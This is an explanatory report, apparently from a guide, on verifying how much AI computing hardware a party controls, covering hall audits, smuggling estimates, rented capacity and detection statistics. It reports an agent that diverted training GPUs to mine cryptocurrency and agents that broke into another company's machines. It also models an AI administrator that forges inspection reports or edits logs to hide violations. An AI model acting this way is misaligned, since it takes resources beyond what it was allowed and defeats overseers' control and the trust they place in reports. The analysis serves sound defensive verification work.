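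Allowing useful work is much harder. If the operator may run an approved language model, the verifier has to leave memory free for it, and a different model of the same size would fit there too. In theory, the verifier could scramble the approved program and its own challenges into one package that the prover can run but can't take apart or modify. Known methods for scrambling a program this thoroughly are far too slow for a large AI model. It's also hard to define what the prover mustn't compute, because even an honest run of the approved model produces many intermediate results that could be useful for something else.

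A verifier may rarely need to solve this problem. For example, two rival states that want some GPUs to run only one approved model could have technicians from both sides install the model together and then guard the machines.

### From "at least" to "no more than"

Timed challenges can help establish a maximum if the verifier already knows the total. Suppose inspectors have found that the machines in a closed room can store *C* bytes, and a proof of erasure shows that at least *V* bytes hold the verifier's data. The memory *F* that is left for anything else must then satisfy

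*F* ≤ *C* − *V*.

The same reasoning applies to computing speed. If the room contains *N* accelerators that can each do at most *r* operations per second, and together they complete a task of *W* operations in *T* seconds, the unused capacity *U* during the test satisfies

*U* ≤ *N* × *r* − *W* / *T*.

The memory limit can be much tighter than the computing limit. If the example hall's 1,024 accelerators do the task at 90 per cent of their top speed, the remaining 10 per cent equals about 102 accelerators, and the verifier can't tell whether it was lost to ordinary inefficiency or used for secret work. If every server has 1 gibibyte that can't be wiped, the 128 servers together have about 137 GB, slightly less than the memory of one H200. The verifier also has to allow for pieces it didn't request. About 6,900 successful random challenges give 99.9 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1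 per cent of the data is missing, which leaves up to another 144 GB of accelerator memory unaccounted for.

These limits hold only if the inspectors count everything, including ordinary memory, disks and switches. If they miss a machine, the calculated maximum is too low. The prover also has to fill all the counted storage at once, with the outside links disconnected, and the verifier must have based the deadlines on the fastest machine in the room. Guards have to keep new hardware out during the test.

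The table shows the results for the example facility if the verifier disconnects the outside link but relies on the prover's list of machines. The computing task is large enough to need all 1,024 H200s, with a deadline that allows for their normal efficiency.

| Version | Computing task | Filling the listed memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | Passes | Passes |
| Decoys | About 7 per cent late | 9 terabytes missing |
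| Extra servers | Passes, with 64 chips to spare | Passes, but the unlisted memory can hold anything |
| Rented capacity | Passes | Passes, but copies elsewhere survive |

The decoys are the easiest to expose. With 6.25 per cent of the accelerator memory missing, 108 random challenges have a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one piece the prover doesn't have. But the prover could store the missing 9 terabytes in the ordinary memory and disks of the other 120 servers, so the verifier must either fill those too or set a deadline they are too slow to meet.

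The extra servers go undetected because nobody challenged them. The floor walk solves this problem, because inspectors who find 136 servers can include all of them in the test or have the extra eight removed. A power meter isn't enough, since the prover can switch the extra servers off during the test and turn them on again afterwards.

No test inside the hall limits the rented machines. Disconnecting the link stops them from helping with the answers, and a complete wipe removes any large model from the hall. But once the link is reconnected, the prover can copy a 2-terabyte model back from a rented server in 4.4 hours.

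## Looking for computing power that was never declared

Wiping the example hall does nothing to a copy of the model on a rented server. Every method so far starts with a known building or a list of machines, while the claim that the system has no other accelerators is about the rest of the world. The total number of accelerators the prover can use is

*T* = *D* + *B* + *R* + *U*,

where *D* is the number in the declared hall, *B* the number in other buildings, *R* the number it rents and *U* the number it uses without their owners' consent. A perfect inspection shows that *D* is 1,024. This proves that *T* is at least 1,024, but it could be any larger number. To prove "no more than 1,024", the verifier has to show that the other three are zero.

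Baker and colleagues point out that undeclared chips may be spread across many sites instead of kept in one hidden data centre. A total of 64 hidden accelerators is far below the scale they have in mind.

### Production and sales records

The search can start with the manufacturers, because few companies make advanced accelerators and someone bought each chip now in a hidden building. If manufacturers have made *P* chips, and the verifier has located *V* of them and documented *L* as scrapped, then *P* − *V* − *L* are unaccounted for. With a complete list of serial numbers, the verifier could detect even one missing chip.

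Outsiders don't have such a list. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the research group Epoch AI estimates sales from company reports, analysts and the media. The unit for such totals is often the *H100-equivalent*, the computing capacity of one H100 at 8-bit precision. An H200 also counts as one. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts worldwide sales since 2022 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. An error of 1 per cent in that total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill about 195 halls like the one in the example.

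Serial numbers are most useful once someone has found a machine. In November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs in a Shanghai data centre to a Malaysian customer that had legally received it as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The sales records explained part of the rack's route, but the rack was discovered through loan documents, which a buyer who pays cash would not leave. GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the documents listed the rack as security for 96 million yuan, about $14 million.

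Sales records also depend on the buyer's honesty. According to a plea agreement described by The Wire China, a man named Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for around $160 million, through a company called Hao Global. Lenovo said this was an ordinary US sale to a customer who had falsified its identity and paperwork. A verifier who relied on Lenovo's records would have looked for the chips in the wrong country.

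A verifier can check a single buyer by comparing its imports with the machines at its sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more GPUs than NVIDIA catalogued at its sites. That gap is somewhat smaller than the account carried by MEXC implied. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China, since chips can be missing from a data centre for other reasons.

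### Customs records

When goods cross a border, both countries normally record them, so a verifier can compare the two records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling. The gap does not prove smuggling, because countries can also differ in how they classify goods or decide where a shipment came from.

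Trade codes add further uncertainty because, as World Trade Atlas warns, they can't separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. Even if the whole gap were AI servers, it would be too coarse a measure to reveal the eight hidden in the example facility. Malaysian customs valued 30 AI servers it seized in October 2026 at $12.2 million, or about $407,000 each. At that price, the gap represents about 7,900 servers, and eight would be 0.1 per cent of that number.

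Inspecting the cargo reveals much smaller quantities. Malaysia seized 30 servers in the free trade zone of its main airport (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). The paperwork described them as electric components, so searching the declarations alone for AI chips would have missed them. Officials linked the servers to a group whose earlier attempts included 72 servers seized in June.

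Some smugglers do name the chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth $268,000, less than the price of one of the seized servers. Some records listed no weight or freight cost, or gave suspiciously round values, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

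Purchasing records can reveal even smaller quantities. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists one contract for four A100s and a tender for two A800s. These records are available because public institutions publish their purchases, which private companies don't have to do, and C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the flow of chips.

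### Electricity, heat and satellite images

Running chips need power and cooling. The table covers the example facility's servers at full load, excluding cooling equipment. The last column shows their heat spread over a square 100 metres on each side, roughly the area covered by one pixel from the thermal sensors on Landsat satellites.

| Hidden accelerators | Racks | Power | Heat per square metre |
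|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 82 kilowatts | 8 watts |
| 1,024 | 32 | 1.31 megawatts | 131 watts |
| 10,000 | 313 | 12.75 megawatts | 1,275 watts |

A rapid charger for electric cars can draw more power than the 64 accelerators. A site with 10,000 accelerators is harder to hide from the electricity company, because it usually needs its own substation or a large industrial connection. But an existing factory may already have such a connection, and a site with its own gas generators may not need one.

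Electricity companies can find very small sites when the power is stolen. Malaysia's energy ministry said in November 2025 that illegal cryptocurrency miners had cost the national electricity company about $1.1 billion since 2020, at nearly 14,000 premises. That is about $80,000 per site, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would buy slightly more electricity than eight servers use in a year. Theft can be detected because it leaves a gap between the power supplied and the power billed, so this method would not find a hidden site that pays its bills.

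Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose both their GPU imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a data centre has imported 10,000 H200s but never draws more than 5 megawatts, many of the chips are either idle or somewhere else. Comparing the two disclosures would not reveal a site that never registered as a data centre.

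Satellite photographs can show construction, cooling equipment and transformers. They work best for sites too large to pass for an ordinary warehouse, and the 34 racks in the extra-servers version of the example facility would fit in a small warehouse. Heat is also hard to detect. The midday sun delivers up to about 1,000 watts per square metre, so 8 watts per square metre from eight servers would be lost in the background. Images taken at night avoid the sun, but much of a data centre's heat leaves as warm air, which the wind carries away. Thermal cameras with finer resolution help if the verifier already knows where to point them.

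Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Public counts of computing clusters have the same weakness. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters and says the figures cover only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds.

### People who know about the site

The people who buy, install and repair hidden chips could report them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, because they need no new technology. The chance of exposure is calculated in the same way as for random inspections. If each person who knows about a hidden site has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a site known to 200 people has a 98 per cent chance of exposure within the year, but one known to two people has only a 4 per cent chance. The eight missing servers could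 easily be known to that few people. The assumption of independence also fails if a government frightens everyone at once. An AI system that orders equipment and manages the machines lowers the chance of exposure further by reducing the number of people who know.

A tip is especially valuable because it tells other investigators where to look. In August 2002, an Iranian exile group publicly revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Outside analysts then studied it in commercial satellite images, and international inspectors visited the following February.

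Journalists also find people willing to talk. Fortune (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report on Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on rented servers with NVIDIA chips. They planned to take the models home. No satellite image or customs record would have revealed this, since the chips never moved.

### Reading the Lava finding

On 22 October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding 4,724 NVIDIA GPUs, including 32 B300s, at internet addresses that location databases place in China, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Lava had searched the internet for copies of DCGM Exporter, NVIDIA's GPU monitoring tool, that operators had left open to anyone. The B300 is one of the most powerful chips that American rules bar from China.

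Lava found only that software at these addresses reported having these GPUs, and the reports were unsigned. There is no sign that anyone faked them, and some details fit real servers. For example, about 86 per cent of the 374 Blackwell GPUs appeared in groups of eight. But to count the chips as found, a verifier would need to match their identifiers with NVIDIA's records or get signed responses from them.

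An internet address is also poor evidence of location. Lava cautioned that a proxy, a private network or a tunnel could route traffic through China while the hardware is elsewhere. Timing a signed reply from the hardware could narrow down how far away it is. Lava also said its finding does not establish any export violation. For the B300s, that would depend on where they are, how they got there and whether anyone had a licence. The same list included 1,156 RTX 4090 gaming cards, which the United States has restricted only since 2023, so some may have entered China legally before then.

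The press coverage went further. The Tom's Hardware headline *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* calls the chips illegal, although the article says that Lava can't pinpoint where they are. Lava's post didn't name the carrier, and the link to China Telecom came from The Information. Even if that link is correct, the servers may belong to someone else, because a telecoms company assigns addresses to its customers.

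The published GPU counts for China also differ. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) covers an earlier disclosure by Lava, based on scans between March and May. Lava counted just over 12,000 GPUs worldwide, including 5,274 in the United States, 2,054 in Romania and only 1,967 in China. If China had 4,724 of that total, as in the other count, these three countries would account for 12,052, leaving almost none for the rest of the world. The two figures for China probably come from different scans or different ways of assigning addresses to countries, but the published accounts don't explain the difference.

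The finding gives a verifier good reason to investigate the operators of 32 particular GPUs. It can't be used to estimate how many B300s are in China, because the search could find only machines whose operators had left the monitoring tool exposed. Anyone hiding a data centre would probably secure that tool first.

### How much could be hidden

The best-developed estimates of hidden hardware concern chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, produced the first. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI then built its own.

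| Estimate | Period | Central figure, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because it counts more chips, about 466,000 compared with 378,000, and partly because it assumes that more of them were powerful recent models.

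Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. Starting from chips reported missing in court cases and news stories gives about 530,000. Multiplying the number of Chinese sellers by sales per seller gives about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates have very wide ranges and rely partly on the same reporting.

The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the total is 400,000 if they detect 25 per cent of all smuggling, 1 million if they detect 10 per cent, and 125,000 if they detect 80 per cent. Epoch AI chose a central detection rate of about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60.

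Even in the best-known case, the value of the servers that reached China is uncertain. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026) warns readers of the Super Micro indictment not to confuse the $2.5 billion of servers that the front company bought with the $510 million or more that prosecutors specifically describe as going to China. Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion reached China, because the indictment also says that most of the servers did.

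NVIDIA's figure of less than half of 1 per cent covers only recent court cases. If detected cases are a quarter of the total, half of 1 per cent becomes 2 per cent, which is closer to Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. NVIDIA and Epoch AI disagree more about how much the smuggled chips matter to China. NVIDIA calls them a drop in the bucket compared with China's own computing capacity, while Epoch AI's central estimate makes them about a third of all the capacity China has.

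None of this helps much with a single prover, because Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, about 1,280 times the capacity of the example hall.

### Rented machines and customer checks

Renting chips leaves even less public evidence than smuggling them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud providers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, so ownership records can't show how much computing power these companies rent.

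The cloud provider is the one party that knows how much a customer rents. In a customer check, it asks who is signing the contract, who owns that company and who will benefit from the work. A check that stops at the name on the contract is easy to pass. In the case of the engineers with the hard drives, according to Tom's Hardware, a subsidiary registered in Singapore had signed the earlier rental agreement. The Malaysian data centre later asked its client to register locally, which made the customer on paper a Malaysian company.

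The United States now requires deeper checks in some cases. On 19 November 2026, BIS, the export-control agency, published an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect the same day. Under its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, anyone who supplies advanced American chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

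A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 15,832 units. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s,

close to the figure of about 750 that TechCrunch reported. That is almost three-quarters of the example hall. A customer who rented the hall's 64 missing accelerators would use only 8 per cent of the allowance.

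The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre begins to serve a covered customer above the threshold, it needs a licence even though no hardware has moved. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says that data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. It also describes an exception for the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies, unless they include generative models.

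Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers' ownership and record the answers. If a data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by avoiding the question. Jones Day adds that the rule can also apply when someone else uses the machines to train a model for a covered company.

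These checks still leave a verifier with large gaps. The threshold covers a single data centre or "linked" ones that share resources or work, and two unrelated providers may not know that they serve the same customer. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and had supported a bill to give it power over such rentals. The larger limitation is that the rule depends on where a customer's owners are based rather than on whether the customer has declared the machines, so an American or European prover could rent 10,000 undeclared accelerators without triggering it.

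### Machines used without their owners' consent

An AI system that administers computers might also use machines that nobody assigned to it. In at least one documented case, an agent misused computing power during training. In a technical report published at the end of 2025, a research team linked to Alibaba described how its ROME agent had diverted GPUs from training to mine cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks required this.

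The first sign of this came from the cloud provider's firewall, which flagged unusual traffic from the training servers. The team suspected an ordinary security problem until it compared the times of the alerts with the agent's logs and found the cause. If the agent had been able to edit those logs, the team would still have had the alerts but might not have been able to explain them.

The GPUs in that case belonged to the project, so a count of declared hardware would have included them. However, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face reached another company's machines. A verifier therefore can't assume *U* is zero just because the prover gave its system no outside accounts, although the incident is not evidence that AI systems seek out extra accelerators.

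The owners of the machines hold most of the evidence of unauthorised use, but they may not be looking for it. Nearly 60 per cent of the GPUs in Lava's worldwide sample were idle when it checked them, though Lava said that this doesn't represent the wider industry. An owner who isn't running anything on a machine won't notice an intruder's job slowing it down, so the first sign may be the electricity bill. A verifier can ask cloud companies to report unauthorised use promptly and to keep records that the intruder can't reach, but it can't inspect every computer connected to the internet.

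### The example facility's rented machines

If the undeclared computing power is rented, satellite images and customs records are useless, because the extra machines are in a legitimate data centre whose owner has nothing to hide.

The verifier can ask providers whether they rent computing power to the prover. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so asking five companies could cover much of it. The remaining 29 per cent, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, is spread over many smaller owners. Providers can search only for names they know, so the verifier needs to give them a list of the prover's subsidiaries, directors and payment accounts. The network tap on the hall's outside link can add the addresses that the system contacts, but it would miss those used for rented jobs started from another office.

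An auditor can use the prover's accounts to estimate *R*. If renting an H200 costs $3 an hour, one running all year costs about $26,300, and 64 cost $1.68 million. An auditor who can explain all but $1 million of the prover's annual spending knows that the prover paid for at most about 38 H200s running all year, or about 460 running for one month. This limit depends on the rental price, and it fails if a parent company, a customer or a government pays.

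## Reaching a verdict: a worked audit and what to do with a mismatch

An unexplained million dollars in the prover's accounts could have paid for 38 hidden H200s, or it could come from a mislabelled invoice. To find out which, the verifier has to combine the discrepancy with other evidence, and how much that evidence is worth depends on who might be lying and what they control.

### Choosing methods by trust

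The easiest audit is one that both sides want. A cloud company renting out the example hall wants to keep its customer, and the customer wants to know that it is getting 1,024 accelerators. The company can install any extra equipment itself, and both sides can accept the chip maker's keys. They can answer most questions with signed reports and an occasional timed challenge, so they don't need guards or shielding. Baker and colleagues mention a cooperative pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used confidential computing to run safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

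A regulator has to assume that the company may cheat, but it has powers that a customer lacks. It can demand accounts, enter the building and protect whistleblowers. If the same law covers the chip maker, the regulator can usually rely on the maker's keys as well. It should install the meters itself, or pay a contractor to do so, and keep the meters' signing keys. The company's telemetry, cameras and photographs don't count as proof in this case, though inspectors can still use them to decide where to look.

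Rival states can share very little equipment. Cankaya would not trust any chip made or assembled outside the country that relies on it, even after an inspection. He applies a similar rule to software that can't be formally verified. He accepts simple parts without chips, such as optical splitters, with only occasional inspection. For everything else, each state supplies its own devices and holds its own keys, as in the network tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed. The chip maker's signature is no longer enough, and neither are electricity bills from a company that the prover's government can influence.

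Baker and colleagues are less strict. They suggest that the states agree on one simple, open design for each monitoring device, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. This would require less duplicate equipment, but it relies on finding hidden changes inside chips. Nobody can yet do that dependably, so Cankaya's rule is safer for now.

An AI system may administer the site in any of these cases, even if the operator is honest. If one does, the installers should work from instructions the AI did not write, and people outside the site should hold the keys. The verifier has to discard the inventory, the badge logs, the operator's camera footage and anything else the AI could alter. Staff interviews are also less useful, because the staff may know only what the AI has told them.

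| Situation | Who installs the equipment | Who holds the keys | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides want the audit | The operator | The chip maker | Guards and shielding, as unnecessary |
| Regulator and company | The regulator or its contractor | The chip maker for chips, the regulator for meters | The company's telemetry, cameras and photographs |
| Rival states | Each state, while the other watches | Each state for its own devices | Chip makers' signatures as sufficient proof |
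| An AI administers the site | People working from independent instructions | People the AI can't direct | Anything that passes through the AI's systems unprotected |

The AI itself might be able to help the verifier. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report any they see. People could remove that behaviour, but they would then be potential witnesses. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that, with a few years of research, developers could probably make the systems of the time refuse to violate international agreements, but that this might be extremely difficult with future systems. A report from such a system could give inspectors a valuable lead, but if the system reports nothing, they have only another self-report.

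### The audit of the example facility

Suppose the verifier applies every method to the three false versions of the example claim. The table shows the chance that each method misses each version, where 100 per cent means the method can't detect that version.

| Method | Decoys | Extra servers | Rented capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed reports with a 5-millisecond deadline | 100% | 100% | 100% |
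| Walking the floor and counting | 100% | 5% (assumed) | 100% |
| Opening 20 servers from the inventory | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Seals from an earlier visit | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Power meters on the racks | 100% | 50% (assumed) | 100% |
| Network tap with 3,000 random checks | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Computing task with the outside link disconnected | 50% (assumed) | 100% | 100% |
| Filling the memory with the outside link disconnected | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
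| Asking the five largest owners of AI chips | 100% | 100% | 29% (assumed) |
| Auditing the accounts | 100% | 50% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |

The decoys' missing chips are 100 km away, and the decoys contain heaters that draw as much power as real servers. The figure for seals assumes the prover can defeat each seal unnoticed 90 per cent of the time. The extra servers run on their own network, so they don't disturb any seals or send anything through the tap. The computing task should finish about 7 per cent late if there are decoys, but finishing times also vary in honest halls, so the table assumes the delay falls within the verifier's tolerance half the time.

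The memory test's 0.1 per cent figure, which makes it look almost unbeatable by decoys, holds only if the prover's slower storage can't respond in time and inspectors have found every cable and transmitter. Published trials of such tests covered single machines, so relying on this figure alone for a hall of 128 servers would be unwise.

The figures for rented capacity depend most on the prover's choices. The tap's 5 per cent is based on the assumption that one group of packets in 1,000 carries recognisable instructions to the rented machines. The 29 per cent is based on the assumption that the prover chooses a provider at random, weighted by the provider's capacity. A careful prover would evade all three methods that might catch it by renting from a small provider, having a parent company pay, and starting the jobs from an office elsewhere.

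Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating prover will choose the violation the verifier is least likely to detect, so an audit is only about as strong as its weakest part. More checks for decoys won't stop a prover who can rent machines unnoticed. The prover could also combine small violations, such as 20 missing chips, 20 extra ones and 20 rented ones. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each kind of violation at half the total that matters.

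### When checks fail together

In the decoy version, opening 20 servers misses with probability 0.25 and the computing task with probability 0.5. If the checks are independent, the chance that both miss is

0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Independence means that a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more likely. If every sample that misses the decoys coincides with a computing task that also misses them, the chance that both miss is 0.25. This is the highest possible chance given each check's miss rate, because the two checks can't both miss more often than the better one misses.

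A shared network can do more damage because it raises the miss rate of each check. Suppose that the inspectors upload their findings through the hall's network, and the timing equipment sends its result the same way. The AI that administers the network wants to hide the decoys, and it has a probability *c* of being able to replace both reports with clean ones. The chance that the verifier misses the decoys is then

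*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.125.

| Chance that the AI can replace both reports | Chance that the verifier misses the decoys |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 40% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

Further checks over the same network can't reduce the miss rate below *c*. Eight more independent checks that each miss half the time would lower the miss rate to about 0.05 per cent over a trustworthy connection, but only to slightly above 40 per cent if *c* is 40 per cent.

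Inspectors can keep the AI from altering their findings by writing them down and carrying them out of the building. The timing equipment can sign its result before sending it over the network. The AI could still block the signed report, so the verifier has to treat a missing report as an alarm. These precautions extend the independence test from a single sensor to the whole audit, which is necessary because two sensors that each pass the test can still share a cable, a contractor or a power supply.

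Checks can also fail together because they start from the same information. In the version with extra servers, the signed reports, the sample, the computing task and the memory test all use the prover's inventory, which omits those servers. All four checks pass every time, so their combined miss rate is still 100 per cent. Only methods that start from the building, the power supply or the accounts can find the unlisted machines.

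A whistleblower programme is a check of its own, and it also helps to protect the equipment used for technical checks, because people involved in tampering could report it. Baker and colleagues note that defeating a technical check usually takes people, such as engineers to find a flaw in a chip or technicians to open the machines. One of their interviewees, who had worked in chip manufacturing, said that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several approvals and becomes known to many people in the company.

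### The covert adversary

A verifier may not need to make cheating impossible. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* describes a *covert adversary*, who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid detection. The deterrence condition for locks, *P* × *C* > *G* (the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain from cheating), comes from this model.

This is why Cankaya relies on random checks, which cost far less than defences that have to stop every attempt. If a prover cheats for a year and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught each week, it has about a 7 per cent chance of never being caught.

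Suppose the prover secretly uses the 64 missing H200s for a year. Renting the same number at $3 an hour would cost $1.68 million, so let that be *G*. If the penalty is $5 million, the prover has no reason to cheat as long as

*P* > 1.68 / 5 ≈ 0.34.

The two independent checks detect the decoys 87.5 per cent of the time, which is more than enough to deter the prover. If the AI can replace both reports 40 per cent of the time, detection falls to 52.5 per cent, which is still enough. If it can replace them 90 per cent of the time, detection falls below 9 per cent, and the penalty would have to exceed $19 million to deter the prover.

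The calculation is much less certain for states, because nobody can reliably estimate the value of a strategic advantage. It also assumes that the prover knows *P* and bears *C*.

A fine gives an AI system's operator a reason to supervise it better, but the system itself may be indifferent. If *C* is zero for the party that decides to cheat, even certain detection won't deter it. An AI pursuing a goal might still avoid detection because the operator would probably shut it down before it had finished. But that reason disappears once it has finished, or if it can finish before anyone reacts.

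A human prover who needs to succeed only once presents the same problem. Copying a 2-terabyte model over the example hall's outside link takes 4.4 hours. An audit of last month's traffic might prove that the model was copied, but it can't retrieve the copy. With a 5 per cent chance of detection each week, a four-week project has an 81 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, and the result may be valuable enough for the prover to accept any later penalty. The verifier therefore needs limits set in advance, such as a slow outside link, or alarms that bring someone to the hall within hours.

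A state's secret rehearsals also make *P* harder to estimate. Cankaya replies that a rehearsed attack must still get past every layer at once, each time, and make the verifier's devices produce false reports that survive later audits. These requirements make an attack much harder, but a verifier who estimates *P* from public tests will still overestimate it if the prover has found a flaw that those tests missed.

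### Fault, mistake or deceit

Suppose 1,016 of the example hall's 1,024 accelerators answer a challenge, and the eight that don't all belong to one server. Its power supply may have failed, a technician may have moved it and forgotten to update the inventory, or it may be in another building doing secret work. Any of these would produce the same mismatch.

Deterrence weakens if the prover can always blame a technical fault. The *P* in the covert-adversary condition must be the chance that the verifier both finds the violation and recognises it as deceit. If the checks detect the decoys 87.5 per cent of the time but the verifier accepts an innocent explanation in 70 per cent of those cases, the effective *P* is only 26 per cent, below the 34 per cent needed in the example. But Cankaya warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate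 violation. He cites the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

False alarms can outnumber real violations even when the checks are good. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 sites like the example hall, 10 use decoys. The verifier applies the same two checks at each site and investigates if either raises an alarm. Each check wrongly flags 2.5 per cent of honest sites, and the errors are independent, so about 5 per cent of the 990 honest sites, or about 49, trigger at least one alarm.

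| Stage | Sites with decoys | Honest sites | Share of flagged sites with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the checks | 10 | 990 | – |
| Flagged by either check | About 9 | About 49 | 15% |
| Flagged again by an independent follow-up | About 8 | About 2 | 76% |

The follow-up in the last row detects 90 per cent of decoy sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. A verifier who announced a violation after the first alarm would be wrong about 85 per cent of the time. If the follow-up also flags the site, the accusation is probably right, though one in four would still be false.

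The follow-up is this useful only if it is independent of whatever caused the first alarm. If it relies on the same outdated inventory, it might wrongly flag half of the 49 honest sites again, and only 24 per cent of the sites flagged twice would have decoys. Sending someone to look for the missing server would be a better follow-up.

Investigating only when both initial checks raise an alarm would produce fewer than one false alarm among the 990 honest sites, but it would find fewer than 4 of the 10 sites with decoys. It is therefore better to investigate when either check raises an alarm and to require stronger evidence before making an accusation.

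The calculation also depends on how common cheating is. If 100 of the 1,000 sites used decoys, 66 per cent of the sites flagged in the first round would be among them. Two rival states don't have a large number of similar sites from which to estimate the rate of cheating. They may have to rely on intelligence and past conduct, and will probably disagree about both.

### Agreeing on the next step

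The parties should measure the false-alarm rates before the agreement takes effect, ideally by running the checks on a site where both know what is installed. They should also agree on what the prover must disclose after an alarm and how long it has to respond. Baker and colleagues list possible responses in increasing order of severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks of limited scope, a temporary pause of the computing cluster, and partial penalties.

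For the server that didn't answer, the rules might set out the following steps:

1. Within two hours, the operator shows inspectors the server, wherever it is in the building.
2. If the server is there but broken, inspectors check its serial number and seals, watch the repair and test it again.
3. If it is not there, the operator has a day to produce the record of its removal. Inspectors compare this with their own camera footage.
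4. If the records don't match or the server remains missing, inspectors open 60 servers instead of 20 and ask for purchase and transport documents.
5. If the server is still missing after 14 days, other work in the hall stops while inspectors count every machine.
6. On day 30, the verifier issues a finding.

The prover can't be allowed to escape this procedure by refusing access, because it could then stop the inquiry at whichever step would expose it. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can also make refusal itself a violation.

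Cankaya wants the inquiry to end with a reliable finding of either technical error or malice, but asks his readers what procedure would satisfy both parties. For a hardware claim, the rules also need to cover clerical errors, including how many an operator can make before they count as a violation. Some cases will remain unexplained. One workable rule is to count the eight chips as undeclared compute until someone finds them. This reduces the number of chips the prover may run and doesn't require proof of bad faith.

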